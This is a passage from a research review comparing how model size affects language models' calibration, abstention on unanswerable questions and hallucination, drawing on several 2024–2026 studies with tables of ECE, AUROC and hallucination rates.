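Two studies from January 2026 use models of known size. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) tests how well models are calibrated about facts such as where a person died. The test gives the model one sentence for each candidate answer, for example "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". The model's answer is the sentence it gives the highest probability, and its confidence is that sentence's share of the candidates' combined probability. Calibration error is ECE with the same number of answers in every group.

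The researchers also worded each fact in five ways. One estimate averages the confidence in the chosen answer over all five wordings, counting zero for any wording that produced a different answer. Another, based on entropy, is high when the wordings produce the same answer and low when they produce many answers. The table gives the calibration error of the smallest and largest model in each family.

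| Family | Parameters | One wording | Average of five | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 125M → 6.7B | 0.299 → 0.154 | 0.116 → 0.024 | 0.106 → 0.138 |
| Gemma | 2B → 7B | 0.113 → 0.077 | 0.032 → 0.042 | 0.150 → 0.172 |
| Gemma 3 | 270M → 12B | 0.395 → 0.193 | 0.125 → 0.053 | 0.128 → 0.436 |
| Llama 3 | 1B → 8B | 0.170 → 0.086 | 0.036 → 0.048 | 0.288 → 0.433 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B → 9B | 0.247 → 0.114 | 0.083 → 0.034 | 0.162 → 0.371 |

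With one wording, larger models have clearly lower error in all five families, including at every intermediate size. Brier scores for this estimate also fall, from 0.303 to 0.185 in Gemma 3 and from 0.190 to 0.130 in Llama 3. This is good evidence for the opposing case, and it covers the right range because nearly all of these models have fewer than 10 billion parameters.

The pattern is weaker for the average of five wordings, the best-calibrated estimate overall. Its error rises slightly with model size in Gemma and Llama 3, where even the smallest models have an error below 0.04. With entropy, error rises with size in every family, although Kissling and colleagues write that the improvement with size applies to all their methods. The likely reason is that a larger model gives the same answer to more of the wordings, and with entropy, agreement produces a near-certain estimate even when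 the answer is wrong. Wrong answers are common even for Gemma 3 12B, which gets only 54% of the facts right.

Adding wrong answer options considerably reduced the calibration error of models below 1 billion parameters, because their confidence fell faster than their accuracy. The effect was smaller in larger models. The smallest models therefore look worse calibrated on a test with four options than on one with 20.

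A second dataset, Wiki-FACTOR, has one true and three false continuations of each passage. On this dataset, calibration error rose with size in the two newest families, from 0.139 to 0.175 between Gemma 3 270M and 12B, and from 0.189 to 0.284 between Qwen3.5 2B and 9B. Accuracy in Qwen3.5 also rose over the same range, from 46% to 59%. The results include a second confidence estimate, which subtracts the runner-up's probability from the winner's and so is never higher than the first. Using it raised the 9B model's error to 0.544, from which one can infer that these Qwen models were underconfident, whereas the usual complaint about small models is overconfidence.

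In an appendix, the researchers attribute the gains from size mainly to higher accuracy rather than better-aligned confidence, which would considerably weaken the inference about self-knowledge. The test's designers also chose fairly well-known facts because training data were likely to contain them.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, looked at larger models. They tested 11, with known sizes from 7 billion to 123 billion parameters, on four sets of factual questions, and compared ten ways of estimating confidence. Their interest was in three properties that ECE ignores:

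- Robustness means that confidence stays the same when the instructions are reworded.
- Stability means that it stays the same when the answer is reworded.
- Sensitivity means that it changes when the answer's meaning changes.

On these measures, Xia and colleagues found a mild improvement with size that was often inconsistent across model families and methods. Verbalised confidence generally became more robust and more stable in larger models, but not reliably more sensitive. The "mild" finding is mostly about new measures, so it would be wrong to cite it as a failure to find better calibration in larger models. For ECE, Brier score and AUROC, they report results that mostly agree with earlier work in favour of larger models, but with weaker gains. They suggest that earlier studies saw stronger effects because those studies often looked at only one or two ways of estimating confidence.

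Their smallest models are near the top of the range that Kissling and colleagues tested, so size may matter more between 1 and 8 billion parameters than between 8 and 100 billion. This is a guess, because the two studies used different questions and methods.

### Answering when there is no answer

Calibration error does not show whether a model will decline to answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (September 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues measured that decision directly in ten assistants, a smaller and a larger one from each of five families.

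A model's token probabilities come from scores called logits, and the researchers used the scores for the first token of the reply. They listed 17 tokens that typically open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and treated all others as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is the highest score among the answering tokens minus the highest score among the abstaining ones:

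$$\Delta(x)=\max_{t\in\text{answer}} z_t(x)-\max_{t\in\text{abstain}} z_t(x)$$

A margin of zero or more on question *x* means that the model's top answering token is at least as probable as its top abstaining token. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which makes the answering token about 26 times as probable. The sign of the margin matched whether the models then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

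Half the test questions had an answer. The rest asked about things nobody knows, such as future events, came with a passage that did not contain the answer, or were missing one of the documents needed to answer them. AUROC in this study is the chance that an answerable question has a higher margin than an unanswerable one. The figures are averages over three datasets.

| Family | Parameters | AUROC | Answered the unanswerable | Abstained on the answerable | Right decisions |
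|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 4B → 9B | 0.761 → 0.821 | 34% → 11% | 27% → 45% | 69% → 72% |
| Gemma 3 | 4B → 12B | 0.750 → 0.878 | 41% → 26% | 25% → 16% | 67% → 79% |
| Llama 3 | 3B → 8B | 0.723 → 0.809 | 32% → 21% | 39% → 46% | 65% → 67% |
| Ministral 3 | 3B → 14B | 0.818 → 0.875 | 24% → 36% | 29% → 9% | 74% → 78% |
| Phi-4 | 4B → 14B | 0.813 → 0.859 | 32% → 16% | 21% → 37% | 73% → 74% |

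The larger model discriminates better in every family. In four of the five it also answers fewer unanswerable questions, but in three of those four (Qwen, Llama and Phi-4) it abstains more often on questions it could have answered. Much of the drop in errors in those three families comes from abstaining more often overall. Phi-4 14B gives unsupported answers half as often as the smaller Phi-4 model but makes the right decision only slightly more often. Gemma is the only family in which the larger model makes both kinds of mistake less often.

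The Ministral family is an exception only in how often the larger model answers. Ministral 14B gives more unsupported answers than the 3B model, but it also abstains on far fewer answerable questions, and its higher AUROC shows that it is better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A developer could make the 14B model abstain more often by shifting its cut-off, but shifting the 3B model's cut-off would not raise its AUROC.

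Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the internal cause of unsupported answers. These models process text in layers, each containing attention heads, which carry information between words, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the information at each word. Every head and block adds its output to a running total, so the researchers could calculate how much each one contributed to the final margin.

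To find the parts that mattered, they attached an adjustable gate to each candidate and tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In one run they added pressure to close all the gates, and in another they added pressure to open them. They labelled a part commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. Together the two groups make up 2% to 12% of each model's heads and blocks.

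The parts of the network that promote committing to an answer tend to come before the parts that counteract them. The preference for answering therefore builds up first, and the later correction is often too weak to reverse it. On this account, the model answers even though it contains a signal that it should not.

The label "abstention-promoting" is less secure than it sounds, because the gating procedure can give it to a part that pushes towards an answer on every question, as long as it pushes harder on the unanswerable ones. Direct interventions support the label better. Amplifying the parts with that label up to threefold cut unsupported answers from 30% to 20%, but raised unnecessary abstentions from 32% to 42%. Removing the commitment-promoting parts unexpectedly made the models answer more often, and AUROC fell by 0.17 on average. Those parts evidently carry much of the information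 about whether a question has an answer, as well as pushing the model towards answering it.

The mechanism does not explain the effect of size. It appears in all ten models. In Ministral 14B, twice as many parts promote abstention as promote commitment, while in the 3B model more parts promote commitment. Yet the 14B model gives more unsupported answers than the 3B model.

The study suggests that small models contain more of the necessary information than they use. The researchers trained a small classifier to decide from the contributions of the selected parts instead of the margin alone. On the held-out half of the questions, average AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.84 for the five smaller models and from 0.82 to 0.89 for the five larger ones, narrowing the gap between the two groups from 0.08 to 0.05.

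### Is knowing what you know a capability?

A model has to read well to see that a passage lacks the answer to a question, and it has to know something about the world to see that nobody knows the answer. Neither requires it to recognize which facts it has failed to learn. Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions from their study. AUROC was slightly lower in the larger Qwen and Phi-4 models on the questions about things nobody knows, where the model has no passage to check. SimpleQA tests obscure facts, but on models of unknown size, while Kissling and colleagues tested models of known size, but on common facts. None of these studies reports calibration on rare facts separately for several published sizes of one model family, which is the evidence the argument most needs.

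Kadavath and colleagues came closest to testing self-knowledge directly. They trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone, using the share of each model's own sampled answers that were correct as the target. The models predicted this well on the kinds of questions they had trained on. A model trained only on trivia also had some success predicting which mathematics and coding problems it would solve, but its probabilities for those problems were poorly calibrated.

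A model could predict its own success by learning which questions are hard in general, without drawing on its own memory. To test this, the researchers had two models of similar ability, trained on different data, predict both their own success and each other's. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own, but the difference was small enough that much of the skill may come from recognizing questions that are hard in general.

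A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows how well such a shortcut could work. Their estimator used only the chance of a correct answer to each question and ignored the answer given. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC 0.83, close to the top of the range that Yona and colleagues consider typical on factual questions. A small model might therefore be well calibrated without any introspection, if it could recognise which questions were likely to be too obscure for it. That is easier than detecting a gap in its own memory, but it still takes knowledge. To recognise that an engineering award from 2010 is obscure, a model needs a rough idea of how much has been written about it, and a smaller model is likely to have less of that knowledge too.

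## Whole missing subjects and single missing facts

Recognising obscure questions helps a small model more when the facts it lacks make up whole subjects, as in OpenAI's Māori example, because one rule then covers all of them. If the missing facts are scattered among facts it has learned, the model has to judge each question separately. The argument that small models are easier to calibrate depends on their missing whole subjects, while the argument that they are harder to calibrate depends on scattered gaps.

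### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect scattered gaps in a model of any size. They study "arbitrary facts", such as birthdays, where knowing one answer gives no clue to another. In their set-up, the correct answer to each question is chosen at random from a list of possible answers.

Their result uses the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. Whatever the training method, with a probability of at least 99% the base model's error rate satisfies

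$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ \mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Suppose the singleton rate is 20%, each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, and δ, the paper's measure of miscalibration, is 0. With a billion training examples, the model must be wrong at least 18.9% of the time. With a million, the correction for sample size is much larger, so the guaranteed minimum is only 7.7%. The theorem also shows that, with a billion examples, the efficient learner from the earlier proof, which memorises every fact it sees, is wrong at most about 20% of the time. So with enough data, the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate that a base model with δ = 0 can reach.

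Facts that appear once matter because they indicate how many facts never appear at all. The idea comes from Alan Turing. Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two strangers once each. The singleton rate is 2/10, so Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next birthday mentioned will belong to somebody new. The errors that the theorem guarantees are about these new people, not the two strangers, whose birthdays a model could in principle memorise.

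The singleton rate depends on the training text, so the theorem favours neither a small nor a large model trained on the same text. It does not cover facts that a model read but failed to retain, and a small model probably has more of those. Kalai and colleagues note that language models are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles tend to be mentioned in many places and so should have a low singleton rate. They suggest that the models represent this information poorly, since a simple database of titles would be more reliable.

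Scattered gaps are also impossible to recognize from the wording of a question. One of OpenAI's illustrations includes the valid statement that Mia Holdner's birthday is 1 April and the false statement that Colin Merivale's is 29 August. The names don't show which date to trust. A question in Māori, by contrast, differs from an English one in almost every word. The only warning that a birthday is missing is in how the model responds internally to the name.

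### An illustration with 1,000 questions

The following numbers are invented and chosen to favour the small model. Each model correctly answers all of its known questions, half of its partly known ones and none of its unknown ones.

| Model | Known | Partly known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 200 | 100 | 700 |
| Large | 500 | 300 | 200 |

Both models abstain when a question looks unfamiliar and answer otherwise. Known and partly known questions always look familiar, so the outcome depends on how many unknown questions also look familiar.

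| Unknown questions that look familiar | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250 right, 50 wrong, 700 abstentions | 650 right, 150 wrong, 200 abstentions |
| 20% | 250 right, 190 wrong, 560 abstentions | 650 right, 190 wrong, 160 abstentions |
| 100% | 250 right, 750 wrong | 650 right, 350 wrong |

If every unknown question looks unfamiliar, the small model gives a third as many wrong answers as the large one. The two tie when 20% of unknown questions look familiar. Above 20%, the small model does worse because it has many more unknown questions to mistake for known ones.

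The small model's advantage shrinks if we count errors as a share of answers given. When none of the unknown questions look familiar, 17% of the small model's answers are wrong, compared with 19% of the large one's. The advantage disappears once just over 1% of the unknown questions look familiar.

The small model also benefits from having few partly known questions. If it had 200 known, 300 partly known and 500 unknown questions, it would give at least 150 wrong answers, the same as the large model, and more if any unknown questions looked familiar. OpenAI's argument therefore holds only if the small model has few partly known questions.

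### How a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

Models contain an internal signal of familiarity. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found one in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names. Some features were active almost exclusively on one group, across all four kinds of name. In Gemma 2 2B, the best feature for unknown names was active on a nonexistent basketball player called Wilson Brown, on the film title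 "20 Angry Men" and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

These features also affect whether a model abstains. The researchers asked the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names, and it declined to answer some of them. It declined almost all of them when the researchers strengthened the feature for unknown names, and far fewer when they removed that feature's influence from the model's weights. Strengthening the feature for known names made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The feature for unknown names seems to work partly by reducing attention to the name in later parts of the network, which normally retrieve facts about the name through that attention.

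The researchers found the features using autoencoders trained on the base model, so post-training apparently uses a signal that pretraining had already produced. Even a model with 2 billion parameters has this signal, which supports the premise that a small model can detect gaps in its own knowledge, at least for names.

A related mechanism can fail when a model has partial knowledge. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is on by default and makes the model say it has too little information to answer. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features that switch the circuit off, while an unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, leaves it on. The researchers could get the model to claim that Batkin plays chess by artificially activating the "known answer" features.

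This can also happen without any intervention. If Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, the familiar name may still suppress the response "I don't know", and the model then makes up an answer. In the illustration, this is an unknown question that looks familiar. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

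Ferrando and colleagues discarded names that were neither clearly known nor clearly unknown, so we can't infer much about half-known names from the clean separation they found. In a separate test that comes closer to that case, they took questions that the assistant version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, had answered instead of declining, and looked for a feature that was more active before wrong answers. The best feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, which is useful but far from reliable.

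Shrinking a model could make these misfires rarer or more common. Suppose a name must appear in the training data a certain number of times before a model recognises it, and a fact must appear a certain number of times before the model can recall it. A misfire is likely when the name has appeared often enough but the fact has not. If a smaller model needs many more repetitions for both, it will fail to recognise many of the names whose facts it lacks, and will correctly abstain. If names stay easy to recognise but facts become harder to recall, it will misfire more.

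Neither study measured this. Ferrando and colleagues found that strengthening the features had less effect in the two larger models, but that measures how strongly the features influence behaviour, not how accurately they detect ignorance. A small model may also lack Claude's cautious default, since the models in the commit-abstain study tended towards answering first.

### Invented concepts

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested how models handle plausible-sounding concepts that don't exist. They built more than 60,000 of these from pieces of real concepts. To make technical terms, they spliced words together and substituted the results into existing terms, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". To name events, conferences and creative works, they combined a common pattern with a rarer phrase, as in "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any concept that appeared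 in a text collection of 2.3 trillion tokens.

The main questions were whether the concept exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or took place. A second model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and every reply that wasn't an abstention counted as a hallucination. The test therefore roughly estimates how often an unknown question looks familiar enough to answer, which is the quantity that determined the result in the illustration.

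To check whether invented concepts can stand in for rare real ones, Jung and Gonen also tested eight models on real concepts that appeared at most 15 times in the text collection and on common ones that appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept, abstention rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with those for rare concepts, but only at 0.322 with those for common ones. The models also tended to abstain on invented and rare concepts in similar ways, for example by expressing uncertainty or asking for context.

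This is good evidence that models treat invented and rare concepts alike, but the right response to the two can differ, because a model may know the answer to a question about a rare concept, and then abstaining is a mistake. A model also can't partly know a concept that does not exist, so the test doesn't directly measure how models handle partly known facts.

The table shows how often models of different sizes hallucinated, averaged over the four question types.

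| Model | Invented terms | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15.3% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 7.2% | 19.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4.1% | 9.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 9.6% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.3% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.3% | 21.0% |

Up to 14 billion parameters, larger Qwen models do better, which supports the view that smaller models are harder to calibrate. The trend reverses at 32B, where the model is about as bad as the 1.7B model on invented names. Llama 3 70B also does worse than the 8B model, the only smaller Llama in the comparison, on seven of the eight combinations of question type and concept type.

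These differences are large enough to change which model gives fewer wrong answers in the illustration. If 27.5% of the small model's unknown questions looked familiar, as for Qwen 3 1.7B on names, it would give about 240 wrong answers. At the 8B model's rate of 12.6%, it would give about 140. A large model with the 32B model's rate would give about 200.

The wording of the question explains part of the reversal. When asked directly whether invented terms exist, Llama 3 70B was wrong 10.9% of the time and the 8B model 14.3%. When asked what the terms mean, the 70B model was wrong 50.9% of the time and the 8B model 26.4%. Qwen 3 32B was also slightly better than the 8B model at the direct question about terms but much worse when asked where they came from. On terms, the largest models seem no worse at recognising that something does not exist, but they are more inclined to accept a question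 that presupposes it does. On names, Qwen 3 32B did worse than the 8B model even at the direct question, with errors of 8% against 4%, so it may also be worse at recognising invented names.

Hallucination rates differ more between model families than between sizes. On the full benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated 7.3% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 73.3%. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common real ones, so some of their success comes from abstaining more in general. Jung and Gonen did not test Llama 3 70B or most of the Qwen sizes on real concepts. Llama 3 70B may answer more often about both real and invented things, as the largest Ministral model did in the commit-abstain study.

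Jung and Gonen also compared general models with specialised versions of the same size, which helps test OpenAI's idea that partial knowledge of a subject makes it harder for a model to judge its limits. The specialised models had extra training on medical or legal text, and the questions were about invented terms from their field.

| Field | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Mistral 7B: 63.8% | SaulLM 7B: 89.7% |
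| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 66.8% | BioMistral 7B: 76.0% |
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90.1% | MedGemma 4B: 47.2% |

In two of the three comparisons, the specialised models hallucinated more, which fits the idea. MedGemma strongly contradicts it. Extra training can change a model's willingness to answer as well as its knowledge, so none of the three comparisons isolates the effect of knowing more.

### Testing the Māori case

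A limited search found no study that measures abstention by model size in Māori or any other low-resource language, meaning one with little text available for training. A direct test would ask several sizes of one model family the same factual questions, in English and in languages with progressively less training text, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If OpenAI is right, a model too small to have learned any Māori should abstain on nearly every question in Māori, while a somewhat larger one should make more mistakes.

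The nearest studies measure hallucination and mostly find that the smallest models do worst. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) estimated the share of hallucinated tokens in models' answers in 30 languages. Models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters hallucinated significantly more overall than models with 7 to 9 billion. This was true within the Llama and Qwen families, but the two EuroLLM models did not differ significantly, and the larger Gemma model hallucinated more than the smaller one.

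The same study found no correlation between the hallucination rate in a language and how much text that language has. Sindhi, with only 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate at 5.8%, and Hebrew had the highest at 16.8%. This counts against the simple view that models hallucinate most in the languages they know least. But the models may have had a low rate in Sindhi either because they knew the answers or because they declined to answer, so the result doesn't show that they recognised their ignorance.

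*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) found higher hallucination rates in Danish and especially Icelandic than in English and German. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had substantially higher rates in every language, especially Icelandic, although rates did not always fall as model size increased. A model that declined to answer in languages it had barely learned should have had a low rate in Icelandic. This suggests that a model with 600 million parameters can learn to write in a language without learning when to decline to answer in it. The evidence is weak, though, because the software that detected hallucinations may raise more false alarms in low-resource languages. Those languages also tend to need more tokens per sentence, which gives the software more chances to raise a false alarm.

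Size alone does not solve the problem either. *CCL-XCoT* (2025) reports that 85% of answers in English were free of hallucinations, compared with 24% in low-resource languages. Its training method for carrying knowledge from one language to another made Llama 3.1 8B better than the standard 70B model at questions about Singaporean culture in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Only the small model received this training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

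Larger models may also be less likely to lack a whole language's worth of knowledge. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does, which could let it use facts learned in English to answer in another language. A large model that has learned a little Māori might then have the facts to answer many questions but have trouble understanding some of them, while a small model would be closer to the total ignorance OpenAI describes.

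But small models can partly know a language too. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post based on a few prompts, reports that the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Arabic has far more training text than Māori, so the same model may well know much less Māori, or none.

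## Whether size changes calibration or only accuracy

Most of the evidence in favour of larger models is that their calibration error is lower. That error can fall because a model's confidence becomes a better guide to whether it is right, or because the model gets more questions right while its confidence stays the same. Only the first would mean that larger models are better at judging their own answers. Kissling and colleagues thought that accuracy explained most of the improvement they measured, and a study of stated confidence makes the same case more strongly.

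### Confidence that stays the same at every size

Shen tested eleven assistants with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from two tests and stated its confidence. ARC-Challenge contains grade-school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions where a common misconception leads to a wrong answer. For every model on both tests, the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100%.

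If a model always states the same confidence and is right less often than that, its ECE is the confidence minus the accuracy. Each extra point of accuracy then lowers ECE by a point, even if the model's confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Gemma 3 comes close to this pattern. In the table, accuracy plus ECE equals the average stated confidence, assuming the model is overconfident at every confidence level.

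| Test | Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | ECE after Platt scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 1B | 0.255 | 0.687 | 0.94 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| ARC | 4B | 0.726 | 0.224 | 0.95 | 0.031 | 0.544 |
| ARC | 12B | 0.892 | 0.068 | 0.96 | 0.051 | 0.509 |
| TruthfulQA | 1B | 0.237 | 0.675 | 0.91 | 0.088 | 0.489 |
| TruthfulQA | 4B | 0.412 | 0.541 | 0.95 | 0.091 | 0.527 |
| TruthfulQA | 12B | 0.671 | 0.262 | 0.93 | 0.085 | 0.640 |

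As model size increases from 1B to 12B parameters, accuracy on ARC rises by 64 percentage points and ECE falls by 62, while the implied confidence hardly changes. Shen concludes that calibration improves with size because accuracy rises towards a fixed level of confidence, "not because larger models hedge".

The one exception to the trend fits the same explanation. Qwen2.5 3B is more accurate on ARC than the 1.5B model (75.0% against 66.5%), but its ECE is slightly higher (0.229 against 0.210). The sum of accuracy and ECE rises from about 0.88 to 0.98, so the larger model's confidence rose more than its accuracy.

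A model's calibration can worsen when its accuracy falls, even though its size stays the same. Qwen2.5 7B gets 88% of the ARC questions right with an ECE of 0.043, but only 69% of the TruthfulQA questions, with an ECE of 0.211. On TruthfulQA, the smallest models do worse than guessing. Qwen2.5 0.5B gets 22.4% right, where random choice would get about 26%, yet its implied confidence is about 85%. When Shen reworded the prompt for three of the models, their median confidence was still 90% to 95%, with accuracies from 27% to 78%.

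Platt scaling removes most of this error when the error is large. It does little for models that are already well calibrated, and it raises the ECE of Qwen2.5 14B on ARC from 0.023 to 0.033. The remaining error shows no clear trend with size, but smaller models can still be harder to correct. Temperature scaling, a simpler method with a single setting, can move a stated confidence towards 50% or away from it, but never across it. It therefore can't calibrate a model that always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time. It failed for this reason in eight of the 22 combinations of model and test, all involving models with 3 billion parameters or fewer.

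The AUROC results give some evidence that larger models judge their own answers better. In Qwen2.5, AUROC rises from 0.522 at 0.5B to 0.655 at 14B on ARC, and from 0.477 to 0.629 on TruthfulQA. In Llama it barely rises, and Gemma 3 12B does well on one test but no better than chance on the other. In this study, larger models state much the same confidence as smaller ones, are right more often, and are at best modestly better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

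### When the smaller model has the lower error

If confidence starts below accuracy, the same arithmetic favours the small model. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (Rai, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned three sizes of Llama 2 to classify pairs of sentences. In one task, the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The study measured confidence as the probability the model gives to the label it chooses, and also asked each model to state its confidence in words.

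| Parameters | Accuracy | Average probability | ECE | Brier score | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 85.5% | 84.9% | 0.013 | 0.22 | 99.0% |
| 13B | 88.3% | 83.2% | 0.055 | 0.19 | 98.7% |
| 70B | 91.1% | 80.2% | 0.110 | 0.17 | 89.8% |

All three models are underconfident, judging by their probabilities. The 70B model is right 91% of the time but gives its chosen labels an average probability of only 80%. The 7B model makes more mistakes and is slightly more confident, so its accuracy and confidence nearly match. As a result, it has the best ECE but the worst Brier score.

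Neither ranking shows which model is better at distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones. The 7B model has the better ECE because it is wrong about as often as its confidence implies, and its Brier score is worse partly because it is wrong more often. Base-rate uncertainty, the part of the Brier score that depends only on accuracy, is 0.081 for a model that is right 91.1% of the time and 0.124 for one that is right 85.5% of the time. The Brier scores in the table cover all three labels, so they are not directly comparable with these figures. AUROC would have helped show which model makes the distinction better, but the study does not report it.

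On a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, the models were overconfident, and the 70B model did best on both measures. Its ECE was 0.005, compared with 0.014 for the 7B model. Rai and colleagues conclude that calibration has no consistent relationship with size.

*Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) reports a more extreme case, though it tested convolutional networks, which are used mostly for images, and not language models. A network with 22,000 parameters was right 42% of the time and had an ECE of 0.013, while one with 1.2 million parameters was right 72% of the time and had an ECE of 0.110. The smaller network had a low ECE mainly because its average confidence, 42.5%, happened to match its accuracy, much like model S in the first section.

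The confidence that the Llama 2 models stated in words is harder to explain by accuracy alone, because the 70B model hedged more than the smaller ones. The 7B and 13B models put virtually all their answers in the 90–100% confidence band, while the 70B model put only 53% there. The change came between 13B and 70B, mostly above the range of sizes that Shen tested.

### Token probabilities before and after post-training

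The 7B model's stated confidence was 14 points higher than its probabilities, and the gap can be wider on harder questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested assistants on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions with ten options each. The assistants got only 16% to 29% of them right. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities.

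In base models, token probabilities are well calibrated at nearly every size. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared the probability base models gave their top choice for the next token with how often that choice was correct, using 96 recent web texts. ECE was between 0.004 and 0.016 for ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and between 0.006 and 0.013 for seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion. The 72B Qwen2.5 model's ECE was about 0.008 lower than the 0.5B model's, but not clearly lower than the 14B model's.

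A stricter test is whether any correction to a model's whole list of probabilities would improve its predictions. Such corrections generally helped the smallest models more, but they reduced the loss by less than 0.34% for all 45 models tested.

These results support OpenAI's position. Kalai and colleagues argued that pretraining should produce calibrated models if the network is flexible enough, but they didn't establish whether a small network is. For ordinary text, 14 million parameters seem to be enough. The larger models predict the text much better but are only slightly better calibrated. Like δ, however, these results are averages over ordinary text, so they don't show that a small model's probabilities are reliable on rare facts, which make up few of the tokens.

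### Why the same test is harder on a small model

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found another way that accuracy distorts comparisons in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They preregistered their study, publishing their analysis plan in advance, and tested eleven models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tests and tended to be underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

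Hard and easy tests usually differ in subject and format too, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test in which they could vary difficulty alone. It gives the model an American's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

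The simplest explanation is regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so when questions get harder, confidence falls by less than accuracy does. A straight line through the two LifeEval results gives a rough rule:

$$\text{confidence}\approx 0.29+0.56\times\text{accuracy}$$

Suppose a small and a large model both follow this rule. On a test where the small model gets 30% right, its stated confidence is about 46%, so it is overconfident by 16 points. If the large model gets 66% right on the same test, its stated confidence is also 66%, and it looks perfectly calibrated. On an easier test where the large model gets 90% right, its stated confidence is 79%, so it is underconfident by 11 points. Both models set their confidence in the same way, but more of the questions are hard for the small one. A fixed test can therefore make a small model look overconfident when its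 only disadvantage is lower accuracy.

Llama 3.1 shows this with real models. The 8B and 70B versions stated almost the same average confidence on three of the tests.

| Test | 8B: stated, correct | 70B: stated, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Science trivia | 94.5%, 91.1% | 94.7%, 95.4% |
| SAT reading | 85.5%, 83.8% | 85.8%, 91.9% |
| LSAT logic | 88.8%, 33.7% | 89.5%, 38.4% |

On the reading test, both models state the same level of confidence, but the smaller one is slightly overconfident and the larger one underconfident because the larger one is more accurate. Llama 2 7B and 70B differed in stated confidence and these two models do not, so that difference may have been due to the Llama 2 family or to the fine-tuning.

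A model has an advantage if its confidence responds more strongly to difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured this response on LifeEval with a slope that is near 0 if confidence follows difficulty closely and near 1 if it ignores difficulty. The slope was 0.94 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.87 for the 70B model, so a ninefold difference in size changed it little. It was 0.78 for DeepSeek-V3 but 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1, which has the same number of parameters but is marketed as a reasoning model. Training can evidently matter more than size, but training a model to state its confidence does not always remove the hard-easy effect. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one such training method left models overconfident by 23 to 52 points on three harder tests and underconfident on an easier one.

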